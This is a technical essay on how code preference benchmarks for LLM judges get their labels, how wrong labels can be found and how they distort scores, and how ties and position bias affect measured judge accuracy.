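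These averages include the time the panel spent judging correctness, speed and security for comparison with the models. If the preference pairs took about as long, all 309 together cost roughly 1,900 dollars. Only 145 of them ended up in the benchmark, so the total comes to about 13 dollars per pair kept.

The developers on this panel always reported high or very high confidence in their judgements of correctness, speed and security. Saving money by getting extra votes only on the pairs they were unsure about would therefore not have worked.

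### Keeping only undisputed pairs

Each pair was the most different one available for its task, but the developers still gave conflicting votes on 164 pairs, which Liu and colleagues dropped. If a pair with two votes for A and one for B were kept and labelled A, a judge that chose B would be marked wrong for agreeing with a competent developer.

Developers could skip pairs, so a pair had "no conflicting votes" even if one developer voted for A and the other two skipped. Some of the 145 labels may therefore rest on a single developer's opinion.

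Three developers can also agree by chance. Suppose that nobody skips and that every pair is either clear, so that all developers agree, or a matter of taste, so that each developer is equally likely to choose either candidate. All three would then agree on a quarter of the matters of taste. For 145 of the 309 pairs to be kept, about 90 would have to be clear. The other 219 would be matters of taste, and about 55 of them would be kept by chance. Another panel could easily have reversed those 55 labels, which would make up 38 per cent of the benchmark.

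The same total fits a much better benchmark. If every pair is equally clear, and each developer has a 77 per cent chance of picking the candidate that most developers would prefer, then about 145 pairs survive and 97 per cent of their labels match the general preference. Three votes per pair can't separate these two possibilities. Asking ten more developers about each surviving pair could, because on matters of taste they would split roughly evenly. (Liu and colleagues don't make either calculation.)

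The filter removes more than half of the pairs, probably those on which developers weigh qualities differently. For example, one developer likes a compact expression and another wants the steps written out. A judge that comments on everyday code will see many such pairs, and its score on the undisputed ones doesn't show whether it would treat both choices as reasonable. A benchmark builder could keep the disputed pairs with their votes and test whether a judge is less certain when developers are divided.

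The filter does not remove all the ambiguity either. Liu and colleagues looked through the data and found pairs in which each candidate had its own strengths and weaknesses, so the developers' choice was only one of several reasonable ones. With only 145 pairs, the confidence intervals around any judge's score are also wide.

### Voting after running both programs

Zhuo and colleagues built BigCodeArena because people often misjudge code that they have only read. In one of their examples, two models each wrote a website for a photo gallery, and both versions of the code looked reasonable. Running them showed that one produced a working grid of high-resolution pictures and the other fell well short. A vote on the site works like this:

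1. The user types a request, and two models answer it under the names A and B.
2. The site extracts the code from each answer, installs the packages it needs and runs it in an isolated environment.
3. The site shows the two results together once both programs have finished running, so that a faster model gains no advantage.
4. The user can click and type in the programs, edit their code, or ask both models for changes.
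5. The user votes for A, B, "tie" or "both bad". Only then does the site reveal which models wrote the answers.

Users can also give separate verdicts on qualities such as correctness, efficiency and maintainability, but the overall vote supplies the label.

People who can test a program don't always test it thoroughly. Zhuo and colleagues analysed 5,557 recorded sessions in which users interacted with a running program. Of these, 72.0 per cent lasted 30 seconds or less, and 5.5 per cent lasted more than two minutes. Half a minute is enough to see that a page is ugly or a game doesn't start, but many bugs take longer to find.

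BigCodeReward keeps only the 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two turns and at least one code execution. Zhuo and colleagues seem to count a request and its answer as one turn, since the average conversation had 4.12 messages and 2.06 turns. Only 10.5 per cent of the site's 14,123 conversations had a single turn, so most of the missing conversations must have been excluded for another reason, such as having no code that ran or no vote.

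Zhuo and colleagues then turned each conversation into one comparison by joining all the user's requests and keeping only the two final answers. This can leave the judge with less information than the voter had. One user of the site asked for an event planner, filled in its form to check that it worked, and then complained that the page was "very boring looking" and asked for emojis, graphics and brighter colours. In BigCodeReward's format, a judge would get this complaint without the page it refers to. Even when the judge gets the execution results, they show only a screenshot of the new page as it first appears, whereas the user created an event on that page and checked that it appeared in the list.

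BigCodeReward counts "both bad" as a tie, so two excellent programs get the same label as two that crash immediately. That is harmless when only the winner matters, but a reward model used in training should give the excellent programs high scores and the broken ones low scores. BigCodeReward can't test this, although the original votes contain the information. Counting "both bad" as a tie also implies that the programs are equal, when the voter may have thought one was worse.

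The 15 volunteers whom Zhuo and colleagues recruited also contributed conversations, so it is unclear how many of the votes came from people who needed the code. The paper credits exactly 15 of its authors with data annotation, so the volunteers were probably those authors. Only four of the volunteers reported a year or more of experience with JavaScript or TypeScript, the main languages of interactive web pages, although web design was the most common topic on the site.

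### Votes cast during real work

Copilot Arena and EDIT-Bench avoid invented tasks by collecting votes in the code editor Visual Studio Code. As a developer types, the Copilot Arena extension shows two suggested completions, one above the other. Tab inserts the upper one, Shift+Tab inserts the lower one, and continuing to type rejects both. Chi and colleagues count each insertion as a vote and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users in three months. In EDIT-Bench, the user typically highlights some code, describes a change and accepts one of two rewritten versions. Chi and colleagues collected 2,672 accepted edits from 458 users. EDIT-Bench scores models with the handwritten tests, but Mittal and colleagues use the votes as labels in TRACE.

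The chosen code goes straight into the voter's own file, so the voter has a good reason to choose carefully. Votes like these can also give credit to code that fails tests, since, as the Copilot Arena paper points out, an answer can be slightly wrong and still useful. A completion with one wrong variable name would fail every test, but a developer may gladly accept it and correct the name.

The votes are quick, however. In Copilot Arena, the median vote came seven seconds after the completions appeared, which Chi and colleagues take as a sign that users considered both. Seven seconds may be enough to compare two short completions, but users have no chance to run them before choosing. The vote is therefore a prediction that the code will be useful, and the user may delete it a minute later. Chi and colleagues suggest that future versions could measure how long accepted code stays in the file,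 which would help identify votes that users came to regret.

Users also ignore nearly all the suggestions they are shown. Copilot Arena served more than 4.5 million, or about 390 for every vote. Users were less likely to accept either completion when the pair took longer to appear, so Chi and colleagues changed how they paired the models, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. The labels therefore come from the small and unusual part of the work in which a developer paused long enough to look and found something worth accepting.

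The position of the completions is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use these votes as labels. Copilot Arena puts the two completions in random order. This is enough for ranking models, because a habit of accepting the upper completion helps every model equally. But it does not correct individual votes, so if a user accepts the worse completion because it is on top, the benchmark gets a wrong label.

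The percentages published for EDIT-Bench allow a rough estimate of how common this may be, though Chi and colleagues do not make one themselves. Users accepted the left edit 50.8 per cent of the time, the right edit 34.6 per cent, and neither 14.6 per cent, so 59.5 per cent of the accepted edits were on the left. If the extension assigned the sides at random, as Copilot Arena does, the edits on the left were no better on average. One explanation would be that users chose the left edit without comparing the two in 19 per cent of the votes that accepted an edit, and decided the rest on merit. Half of those uncompared choices would have been the better edit anyway, which would leave between 9 and 10 per cent of the labels wrong.

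Mittal and colleagues guard against the habit in their completion data by keeping only votes for the second completion, since a user who chose it is more likely to have looked at both. Because the order was random, this rule doesn't favour any model or style. However, it makes the second completion the preferred one in every pair, so they test each pair in both orders. They did not filter the edits this way, so the users' preference for the left side has probably carried over into TRACE's labels.

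Privacy limits these collections too. The editor extensions collect users' code for research by default, but users can opt out, and the EDIT-Bench instructions recommend doing so for sensitive code. As a result, commercial projects are probably underrepresented. Chi and colleagues were also cautious about publishing their data, and released only a small set of Copilot Arena examples that two members of the team had checked by hand. Zhuo and colleagues report that the set has 114 examples, about 1 per cent of the votes.

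### The user or the outsiders

One vote by the person who needed the code may be better evidence than the majority vote of several outsiders, because the user knows what the request was for, which can be hard for anybody else to work out. One instruction in EDIT-Bench is just the word "remove", which could mean deleting a class or a function. The researchers noticed that the user had highlighted nothing, so there was nothing to delete, and that the file contained faulty functions called `remove_vertex` and `remove_edge`. They concluded that the user wanted working versions of these functions. They are probably right, but they had to infer what the user already knew. The test writers discarded other requests as too ambiguous even with the whole file in view.

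Adding more outsiders doesn't help if they all lack the same relevant fact. Suppose a developer's server runs Python 3.8, and one of two candidates uses the `match` statement, which requires Python 3.10 or later. If neither the request nor the file mentions the version, three outsiders may all prefer that candidate because it is neater, even though it will fail as soon as the developer runs it. A rule that keeps only undisputed pairs would then keep this one with the wrong label.

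On the other hand, a single vote doesn't show whether it was a considered choice, a slip or a personal quirk. Outsiders can take their time, and the benchmark's builder can select them for their expertise. Taking a majority vote among several of them also cancels out some individual mistakes. If each of three outsiders has a 75 per cent chance of choosing the better candidate, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time. Outsiders are also in a similar position to an LLM judge, which sees the request and the code but not the user's plans. If the user's choice depended on a fact missing from the task, the label may be right, but no judge could be expected to predict it.

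Mittal and colleagues compared the two kinds of vote by having three engineers review 30 pairs from each of TRACE's settings and explain which candidate they preferred. The engineers' majority choice matched the original user's on 25 of the 30 completions (83.3 per cent), 20 of the 30 edits (66.7 per cent) and 21 of the 30 chat answers (70.0 per cent). Random guessing would match about half.

A mismatch doesn't show who was wrong. With so few pairs, the differences between the settings could also easily be chance. If they are real, the filter on the completion votes may explain part of the gap, because it should have removed many careless choices from the completions but not from the edits. Missing information is a less convincing explanation in chat, because three annotators had already checked those pairs by hand and kept only the ones with enough context for a meaningful choice.

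A larger check on BigCodeArena better tests whether users know something that outsiders don't. Zhuo and colleagues gave 470 of the 4,731 conversations to two experts, each with more than five years of programming experience. Without seeing the original votes, the experts ran all the code, tried out the results and voted within ten minutes. One agreed with the user 80.4 per cent of the time and the other 86.0 per cent. The two experts agreed with each other 83.2 per cent of the time.

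The two experts agreed with the users 83.2 per cent of the time on average, the same rate at which they agreed with each other. If the users had often relied on private knowledge, the experts should have agreed with each other more than with the users. Most of the remaining disagreements involved pairs in which both programs ran but handled input, error messages or interaction differently, so the verdict depended on what each person happened to try. These results are some evidence that votes cast after running the code are reliable. They are weaker evidence about whether it matters that a voter has a real need for the code, since the volunteers probably made up some of the requests and had no private knowledge to use.

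A user's vote in an editor is still the most direct evidence of which code helped, but a single seven-second decision is weak support for a label. A benchmark builder could keep the user's vote as the label and show the same pair, with the same context, to three outsiders. If they all agree with the user, the pair is a fair test for a judge. If they all disagree, the vote was probably a slip or depended on something the outsiders could not see, and the builder should leave the pair out unless the user can explain the choice. Based on CodePrefBench's estimated cost, checking 500 pairs this way would cost about $3,000.

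## Finding wrong labels and what they do to scores

Test suites, analysers and voters all produce some wrong labels, and a judge loses a point whenever it is right and the label is wrong. After labelling every pair once, a benchmark builder can look for the mistakes in five ways:

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the oracle again | Labels that change between runs, missing packages, reference solutions that fail their own tests | Any mistake the oracle repeats |
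| Apply a second, independent oracle | Mistakes that only one of the oracles makes | Mistakes that both make, for example because the instruction is vague |
| Have people relabel a random sample blind | The approximate error rate of the whole benchmark | Most individual wrong labels, which lie outside the sample |
| Have experts settle disputes between labellers | Which side was right in each dispute | Wrong labels that nobody disputed |
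| Have experts review pairs that strong judges get "wrong" | Many wrong labels for little work | Wrong labels that strong judges agree with |

### Checking labels a second time

Rerunning the oracle takes little effort and can expose many faulty tasks. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, did this with CoderEval, a set of 460 Java and Python tasks with tests. In 59 tasks, the reference solution failed its own tests. They then tried functions that could not be right. One with an empty body passed the tests in nine more tasks, and one that only returned a fixed value, such as 0 or `null`, passed in another 18. They dropped all 86 tasks, nearly a fifth of the set.

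These checks can't detect a plausible wrong solution that passes the tests every time. Crupi and colleagues found a few such solutions later, while reading a sample of cases where a model's verdict contradicted the tests. They also traced 27 per cent of the models' mistaken approvals in that sample to vague task descriptions.

A second oracle helps most if it works differently from the first. If two oracles independently mislabel 5 per cent of the pairs each, they disagree on 9.5 per cent of the pairs and are both wrong on only 0.25 per cent. But the second oracle can also be wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares the original labels of 50,000 ImageNet photographs with two later sets of human labels. The original labels are wrong for 11.1 per cent of the photographs according to one set and 15.7 per cent according to the other. The two sets agree on whether the original label is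 right for only 86 per cent of the photographs.

Of the five checks, only relabelling a random sample gives an error rate for the whole benchmark. The annotators should not see the existing labels, because it is easy to approve an answer someone else has given. They will still make mistakes. In one part of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of photographs that a model could not classify, an annotator working blind found that 41 per cent of the labels were wrong, and Guo raised the estimate to 57 per cent after correcting for errors the annotator had missed. Models seem to miss even more errors. In a similar collection, ImageNet-A, the annotator's labels implied an error rate of 10 per cent, whereas two models acting as judges found only 4 per cent.

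When labellers disagree on a pair, a benchmark builder can drop it, as Liu and colleagues did for CodePrefBench's developer set, or ask another expert to decide. Asking another expert keeps the pair, but it doesn't catch wrong labels that all the labellers agreed on.

The quickest way to find wrong labels is to review the items that strong models fail. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks this way and found that 35.5 per cent had tests that demanded particular implementation details. Guo found 1,892 photographs that all 66 image classifiers got wrong, and 61 per cent of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label. Only 11 per cent were correctly labelled photographs of a single object, the kind of item a hard benchmark needs. Each time a stricter filter halved the number of photographs left, the share with wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4.

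The hard split of CodeJudgeBench consists of pairs that few of the top judges got right. If label errors in code follow the same pattern as in photographs, selecting pairs this way gives the split more wrong labels than the rest of the benchmark, though nobody seems to have checked.

### Delulu's staged checks

Erfanian and colleagues combined several checks for DELULU, their benchmark of code completions with invented names:

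1. Claude Sonnet made a faulty version of each real completion by changing one name, such as a method or an imported package.
2. Four other models judged both completions. A pair scored one point for each model that accepted the faulty completion and half a point for each that rejected the good one. Pairs with less than one point were too easy and dropped out.
3. An isolated container ran both completions to confirm that only the faulty one failed. About 40 per cent of the pairs passed at the first attempt. Claude Sonnet then adjusted the installed software for the others, up to three times, which raised the share to about 75 per cent.
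4. Three experts reviewed the remaining 1,957 pairs. They accepted 1,744, rejected six, and edited the faulty completion in 207, which then had to pass the container check again.

Step 2 would have made the labels worse if it had been the last step. If Claude Sonnet "invents" a method that really exists, good judges will accept the code, so the pair looks difficult and step 2 keeps it. The container check then removes the pair because the supposedly faulty code runs.

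GPT-5.2-Codex's results as a judge suggest that this mattered. In the first, unchecked pool, it judged both completions correctly in 56 to 90 per cent of pairs, depending on the type of error. On the finished benchmark the range was 75 to 96 per cent, even though the easiest pairs had been removed. Wrong labels in the first pool probably explain part of the difference. Another part may come from the restriction to files that run on their own, which are easier to judge.

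The experts who reviewed the pairs saw which completion was supposed to be faulty, so their six rejections (0.3 per cent) are not an error rate for the labels. Erfanian and colleagues overstate this review when they write that it guarantees a benchmark free of label noise. The container check can also miss wrong labels, because an import error shows only that a package is missing from the container, and a package with the "invented" name might exist elsewhere. The set-up software installs the packages that a file imports, which may catch some of these cases.

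### An audit with item response theory

Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the people taking an exam and the properties of its questions at the same time. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used it to find wrong labels from nothing more than a record of which models matched which labels. Their formula for a single item is

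P(model matches the label) = c + (d − c) × σ(k(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and k is how sharply the item separates weak models from able ones. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The floor, c, is the chance that a very weak model matches the label, and the ceiling, d, is the chance that a very able one does.

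On a sound pair, weak models guess and able models are right. If the label is wrong, weak models still guess, but able models pick the better candidate and so miss the label. With k = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.5, the formula gives these probabilities of matching the label:

| Ability θ | Sound pair (d = 1) | Mislabelled pair (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 51% | 49% |
| 0 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 99% | 1% |

Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from items on which better models did better. They then kept those abilities fixed and fitted every item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. They flagged an item if d = 0 explained the models' answers better. A difficult item with a correct label is normally not flagged, because stronger models still match the label more often than weaker ones.

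The researchers collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks evaluate judges and reward models: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The other three are multiple-choice tests: GPQA Diamond (science) and versions of MATH and GSM8K (mathematics). After removing items with tied or unanimous answers, the researchers had 19,164 left and flagged 874 of them.

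GPT-5.4 checked the flags by reading strong models' arguments for and against each label. Leaving aside matters of taste, it judged 95 per cent of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled. It judged 81 per cent of all 874 flagged items to be either mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3 per cent of the 18,290 others. That 3 per cent is about 550, so the flagging method seems to find only a little over half of all such items.

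GPT-5.4 is also another strong model, so its verdicts may repeat the other models' mistakes. Land and Bikel reviewed the highest-ranked items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld a label when both answers were acceptable. The flags can also be wrong when a question misleads all the able models while weak ones guess. This probably happened with six GPQA questions whose answers experts had verified. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flags as items to review, not as corrections.

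In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used a related method to flag questions that better models are less likely to get right. On nine benchmarks, human experts confirmed flaws in up to 84 per cent of the flagged questions.

#### What the audit found in code

Land and Bikel's code results come mainly from RM-Bench, where they flagged 196 of 1,729 code pairs, or 11 per cent. They also flagged one of JudgeBench's 37 coding pairs, and four of 1,120 pairs in a part of RewardBench that mixes code with mathematics. RM-Bench repeats each task in several styles, so its 196 flagged pairs contain fewer than 196 separate mistakes. The audit did not cover any of the five main code preference benchmarks.

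Land and Bikel traced most of the errors to mechanical rules for building and labelling pairs. One RM-Bench task asks for a JavaScript function that returns two counts. The candidate labelled as better ends with `return (evenCount, oddCount);`, which in JavaScript returns only the second count, but the tests missed this. RM-Bench also pairs a very short version of the better answer with a long version of the worse one, to test whether style sways judges. Sometimes the short version leaves out too much. One "better" answer to a request for a Java program described a method in a single sentence and contained no Java.

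Other errors came from older benchmarks. A GSM8K question asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The answer is 240, but the label is 150, and the multiple-choice version copied it. RewardBench also took a pair of Rust functions from HumanEvalPack that average the whole numbers from n to m. The label prefers the function that rounds down. Land and Bikel consider this wrong because the instruction asks for the nearest whole number and the other function rounds up. However, the average is always either a whole number or exactly halfway between two, so "nearest" does not determine which function is right.

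That pair arguably belongs with the remaining errors, which involve items with no single best answer. In a clearer example from RM-Bench, two Rust functions that return the length of a string are identical, and only the text around them differs.

The simplest sign that a label may be wrong is that every model disagrees with it. On 27 items, every general-purpose model disagreed with the label, so Land and Bikel could not fit the formula. They read the items instead and judged 22 to be mislabelled and five to be matters of taste.

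A builder can get most of the benefit without the formula. When items were ranked by how many of the ten strongest models gave an answer that didn't match the label, 91.5 per cent of the top 200 were mislabelled, against 95 per cent with the full method. Having enough models matters more. With all 114 models, 98 per cent of the top 100 items were mislabelled, but the figure fell to 85 per cent with 15 models and 71 per cent with seven. Jiang and colleagues tested 26 judges on CodeJudgeBench, so an audit of that benchmark looks feasible.

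### What random errors do to a score

Suppose that a judge picks the better candidate in a share a of the pairs, which is its true accuracy, and that a share e of the labels are wrong. Suppose also that the errors are random, so the judge does equally well on rightly and wrongly labelled pairs. The judge and the label are both right in a(1 − e) of the pairs and both wrong in (1 − a)e. With only two candidates, they also match when both are wrong, so

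observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, this gives:

| True accuracy | Observed accuracy | Share of apparent mistakes caused by wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 100% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 86% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% |

The last column shows why the apparent mistakes of strong judges are worth reviewing. When a judge with a true accuracy of 95 per cent disagrees with a label, the label is wrong half the time, compared with one time in 20 for a judge that guesses.

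Random errors also shrink the gap between any two judges to 1 − 2e times its true size. With e = 0.05, a true gap of 5 points becomes 4.5. The order of the judges stays the same, apart from chance.

A pair in which neither candidate is better counts as half a wrong label, because a judge will match the pair's arbitrary label about half the time. For pairs built from SWE-Gym patches, a rough estimate was that 1.6 per cent would have reversed labels and about 29 per cent would have no better candidate. Together these are equivalent to an error rate of 16 per cent, so even a perfect judge would score about 84 per cent.

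Correcting real label errors can change rankings a lot or very little. Truong and colleagues report that about 5 per cent of GSM8K's questions are invalid, and that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third lowest to second place after these were corrected. Guo finds that 32 per cent of the photographs in the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard have no correct label, but scoring models against better labels changed the best model's accuracy by only 1 point and moved the top ten models by at most two places. Rankings can change easily when models' scores are close together, as they probably were on GSM8K. They also depend on whether a model makes the same mistakes as the labels.

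### Errors that the judge shares

The formula assumes that a judge is no more likely to be wrong when the label is wrong. To drop this assumption, let s be the share of pairs on which the judge and the label are both wrong. Both are then right on a − e + s of the pairs, and adding the s on which both are wrong gives

observed accuracy = a − e + 2s

A judge with a true accuracy of 90 per cent can get different scores on a benchmark with 5 per cent wrong labels, depending on s, the share of pairs that both the judge and the labels get wrong. If the errors are independent, s is 0.5 per cent and the judge scores 86 per cent. If the judge shares half of the label errors, s is 2.5 per cent and it scores 90 per cent, its true accuracy. If it shares all of them, it scores 95 per cent, the same as a perfect judge. A judge with a true accuracy of 95 per cent that made the same mistakes as the labels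 would score 100 per cent, 5 points more than the perfect judge.

Judges and labellers can share a weakness. If a language model labelled the pairs and prefers long programs, a judge from the same family is likely to prefer them too. The same goes for models that filter labels, as in Themis-CodeRewardBench. People and models can also misread a vague instruction in the same way. In all these cases, a better judge can get a lower score because it disagrees with the wrong labels.

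A judge may also have learned the wrong labels. Land and Bikel found that the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 agreed with 78 per cent of the labels they had flagged in preference benchmarks, compared with 38 per cent for similar models. It was trained on 40 million pairs from public preference data, which may include some of the benchmark items or pairs made from them. Its developers may also have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. The training set itself is not public, so Land and Bikel could not test either explanation.

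Benchmark builders could use this comparison as a routine check. Once they have confirmed that a set of labels is wrong, any judge that agrees with unusually many of those labels is worth examining more closely, even if its overall score is high.

### Correcting only what a favoured judge disputes

Reviewing the pairs on which strong judges disagree with the label finds many wrong labels, but correcting only those labels favours the judges whose disagreements were reviewed. Suppose that judges F and G both have a true accuracy of 90 per cent, that their errors are independent, and that 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong. Both score 86 per cent against these labels. The benchmark's builder reviews only the 140 pairs on which F disagrees with the label. F is right on 45 of these pairs, and the label is right on the other 95.

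| | Judge F | Judge G |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Reviewers decide every dispute correctly | 90.5% | 89.6% |
| Reviewers wrongly side with F on 19 of the 95 correct labels | 92.4% | 88.1% |

Even perfect reviewers give F a small lead, because they never see the five wrong labels that F agrees with. If F's explanations persuade reviewers to overturn a fifth of the correct labels they review, F leads by more than 4 points, although the two judges are equally good.

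The same problem is familiar in medicine, where researchers may retest only the patients on whom a new test and an old one disagree. The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) calls this discrepant resolution and gives its problems special attention.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a careful version of selective correction, for a benchmark in which models identify the meaning of a word in a sentence. A panel of models flagged 363 of 4,917 labels, and independent experts decided each case under a rule fixed in advance. The experts changed 211 labels and kept the other 152, so they did not just follow the models. With the corrected labels, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost five, which raised its overall score by about 3.8 points.

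The paper takes this gain as evidence that the models had not memorised the old labels, since a model that repeated them would have lost points. This inference is reasonable for the 211 items, but the panel picked items on which models disagreed with the label, so any corrections were likely to favour models. The gain provides little evidence about the labels that the panel accepted, where both memorised answers and shared errors would go undetected.

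A builder can reduce the bias by mixing the disputed pairs with a random sample of undisputed ones and hiding the labels and the judges' choices from the reviewers. If the undisputed sample also contains wrong labels, correcting only the disputed pairs is not enough. Taking the disputes from many unrelated judges, or from judges that will not appear in the ranking, also helps.

### Publishing an error rate

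Guo recommends that builders who select items because models fail on them report how many of the resulting labels are wrong, and that model developers report scores on both the original and the corrected labels. There is a good case for publishing an audited error rate with every code preference benchmark, however the builder chose the pairs, because users can't otherwise tell whether a judge that scores 90 per cent has room to improve. OpenAI's estimate for SWE-bench Pro would have been more useful when the benchmark was released than after developers had begun to report scores on it.

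The audit can be small. If reviewers working blind find 20 wrong labels in a random sample of 400, the error rate is probably between 3 and 8 per cent. The sample would cost about $2,400 at the price Liu and colleagues estimated for three developers' time. Benchmarks with several criteria need a separate sample for each, because labels from a test suite and labels from commit messages will have different error rates. The builder should also count pairs with no better candidate separately from pairs with reversed labels, since changing the label repairs only the reversed ones.

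If between 3 and 8 per cent of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect judge would score between 92 and 97 per cent. If several judges on a leaderboard score above 92 per cent, their ranking may partly reflect how well they reproduce the benchmark's mistakes.

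## Measuring agreement between a judge and the labels

Pair accuracy is simple to calculate if the judge always picks A or B. But some judges call the candidates equal, change their answer when the candidates are swapped, or give no usable verdict. The rule for counting these cases can change a score by tens of percentage points.

### Scoring ties

When every pair in a benchmark has a better candidate, the benchmark can ignore a judge's ties, count them as wrong or give half a point for each. In CodePrefBench, Liu and colleagues give half a point, which is what the judge would have earned on average by guessing.

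Under this rule, the majority verdict of three developers scored 59.7 per cent on the 207 security pairs. The score is only slightly better than guessing because the developers called 153 of the pairs (73.9 per cent) equally secure, and each of those earned half a point. They were right on 47 of the other 54 pairs, or 87 per cent.

The same calculation works for the language models in the study:

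| Judge, security pairs | Decided | Right | Ties count as wrong | Half credit | Ties ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers | 54 | 47 | 22.7% | 59.7% | 87.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 11 | 5.3% | 52.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94 | 91 | 44.0% | 71.3% | 96.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 207 | 206 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Gemma-2-9B has a perfect record if we ignore ties, but it decided only 11 pairs. (Liu and colleagues write that models called up to 47.3 per cent of the pairs equal. By the method of their own table, that figure is half of Gemma's share.)

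The rule for scoring ties can reverse a conclusion. Averaged over correctness, speed and security, the developers score 73.2 per cent when ties earn half credit, 9 points behind the best models. When ties are ignored, they score about 86 per cent and lead by 3 points. Neither comparison is entirely fair, because half credit treats a cautious judge like one that guesses, while ignoring ties lets a judge skip the hard pairs. It is better to report both the share of pairs the judge decided and its accuracy on those pairs.

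Ties matter even more in pointwise judging. When Jiang and colleagues had QwQ-32B score programs from one to five, the correct program got the higher score in 46.1 per cent of pairs, got the lower score in 7.3 per cent and tied in 46.6 per cent. QwQ's pairwise accuracy on the same task was 76.9 per cent. Its pointwise accuracy is 31 points lower if ties count as wrong, but only 7.5 points lower if ties get half credit. When the two scores differed, the correct program had the higher one 86 per cent of the time.

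If some pairs are labelled as ties, a benchmark can offer "tie" as a third answer, as BigCodeReward does. A judge that never answers "tie" then gets every tied pair wrong, so if a quarter of the labels are ties, its accuracy cannot exceed 75 per cent.

A benchmark also needs a rule for answers without a usable verdict. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) found that one general-purpose Qwen model answered in the required format on only about 44 per cent of inputs, compared with 99 per cent for a small Qwen model specialised in code. If a benchmark dropped answers without a usable verdict and didn't report how many, readers would not know that the first model's score covered less than half of the pairs.

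### Position bias and the swap test

The swap test shows a judge the same pair twice, with the order of the candidates reversed the second time. If the judge must choose one of them, there are four possible results. It picks the better candidate both times, the worse candidate both times, whichever comes first both times, or whichever comes second both times. Call the shares of pairs with these results R, W, F and S. Then

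accuracy when the better candidate comes first = R + F

accuracy when the better candidate comes second = R + S

average accuracy = R + (F + S)/2

In CodeJudgeBench, Jiang and colleagues average the judge's scores over the two orders in which a pair of responses can be shown. This gives half credit for every pair on which the judge's choice changes when the order is swapped.

The judges' accuracy differed by up to 14 points depending on the order of the two candidates. Claude-3.7-Sonnet and RM-R1-32B favoured the second candidate in all three kinds of task. Qwen3-32B was more accurate in code generation when the correct candidate came first, but in code repair when it came second. The order affected Gemini-2.5-Pro the least.

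The difference between the two accuracies is F − S, so a 14-point gap means that the judge changed its verdict on at least 14 per cent of the pairs when their order was swapped. The true share may be much higher. A judge that picks the first position in both orders on 20 per cent of the pairs, and the second position in both orders on another 20 per cent, has no gap but is inconsistent on 40 per cent. A benchmark should therefore report the share of inconsistent pairs as well as the gap.

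*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures this share on 1,120 pairs of general answers and reports 25.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 76.2 per cent for Llama3-8B. A judge that guessed at random would be inconsistent on 50 per cent of pairs, or 67 per cent if ties were allowed, so Llama3-8B was less consistent than chance.

Newer models still change their verdicts when the order of the candidates is swapped, though to very different degrees. When *BayesJudge* (2026) tested models on summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second candidate in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders only once. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested five recent judges on general chat, with ties allowed. Their consistency ranged from 78.5 per cent of pairs for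 GPT-6 Luna to 89.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5.

Some of these changes may not be caused by order, because a model can also answer differently when it sees the same prompt again. Han and Kim therefore repeated the whole swap test twice more on 500 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached the same combined verdict every time, although its answers depended on the order in 14 per cent of all pairs, so its inconsistency does seem to come from position. Claude Opus 5.5 repeated its combined verdict on only 87 per cent of the pairs, so randomness may explain much of its inconsistency.

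A consistency score also depends on what counts as the same answer. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested older judges on 150 pairs of code translations, each in both orders. BatchEval, a method of prompting GPT-4o, gave 196 correct verdicts out of 300, so it must have been right in both orders on at least 46 pairs. But its reported agreement with itself after the swap is 21.33 per cent, or 32 pairs, which is impossible if agreement means choosing the same candidate.

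Judging from these figures, the calculation probably counted choosing the same position as agreement. A low figure would then be a good sign. Llama 2, with 78.67 per cent agreement and 36 per cent accuracy, would be the judge with severe position bias, and the paper would be wrong to conclude that the most accurate judges are very inconsistent.

Position bias lowers a judge's accuracy more when the judge has to choose among several candidates. On CodeJudgeBench's code generation pairs, AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B score almost the same, 72.9 and 72.4 per cent. Jiang and colleagues also had judges compare each correct program with every incorrect one from the same five attempts, and counted a success only if the judge chose the correct program every time. On programs by Gemini-2.5-Pro, Qwen3-14B succeeded 37.2 per cent of the time and AceReason 29.9 per cent. Jiang and colleagues think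 AceReason's position bias is the likely reason for the gap.

### TRACE's two accuracies

Mittal and colleagues report both "accuracy" and "positionally consistent accuracy" for each judge in TRACE. The latter covers only the pairs on which the judge picks the same candidate in both orders. For code completions, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 55.60 per cent on accuracy and 68.14 per cent on positionally consistent accuracy.

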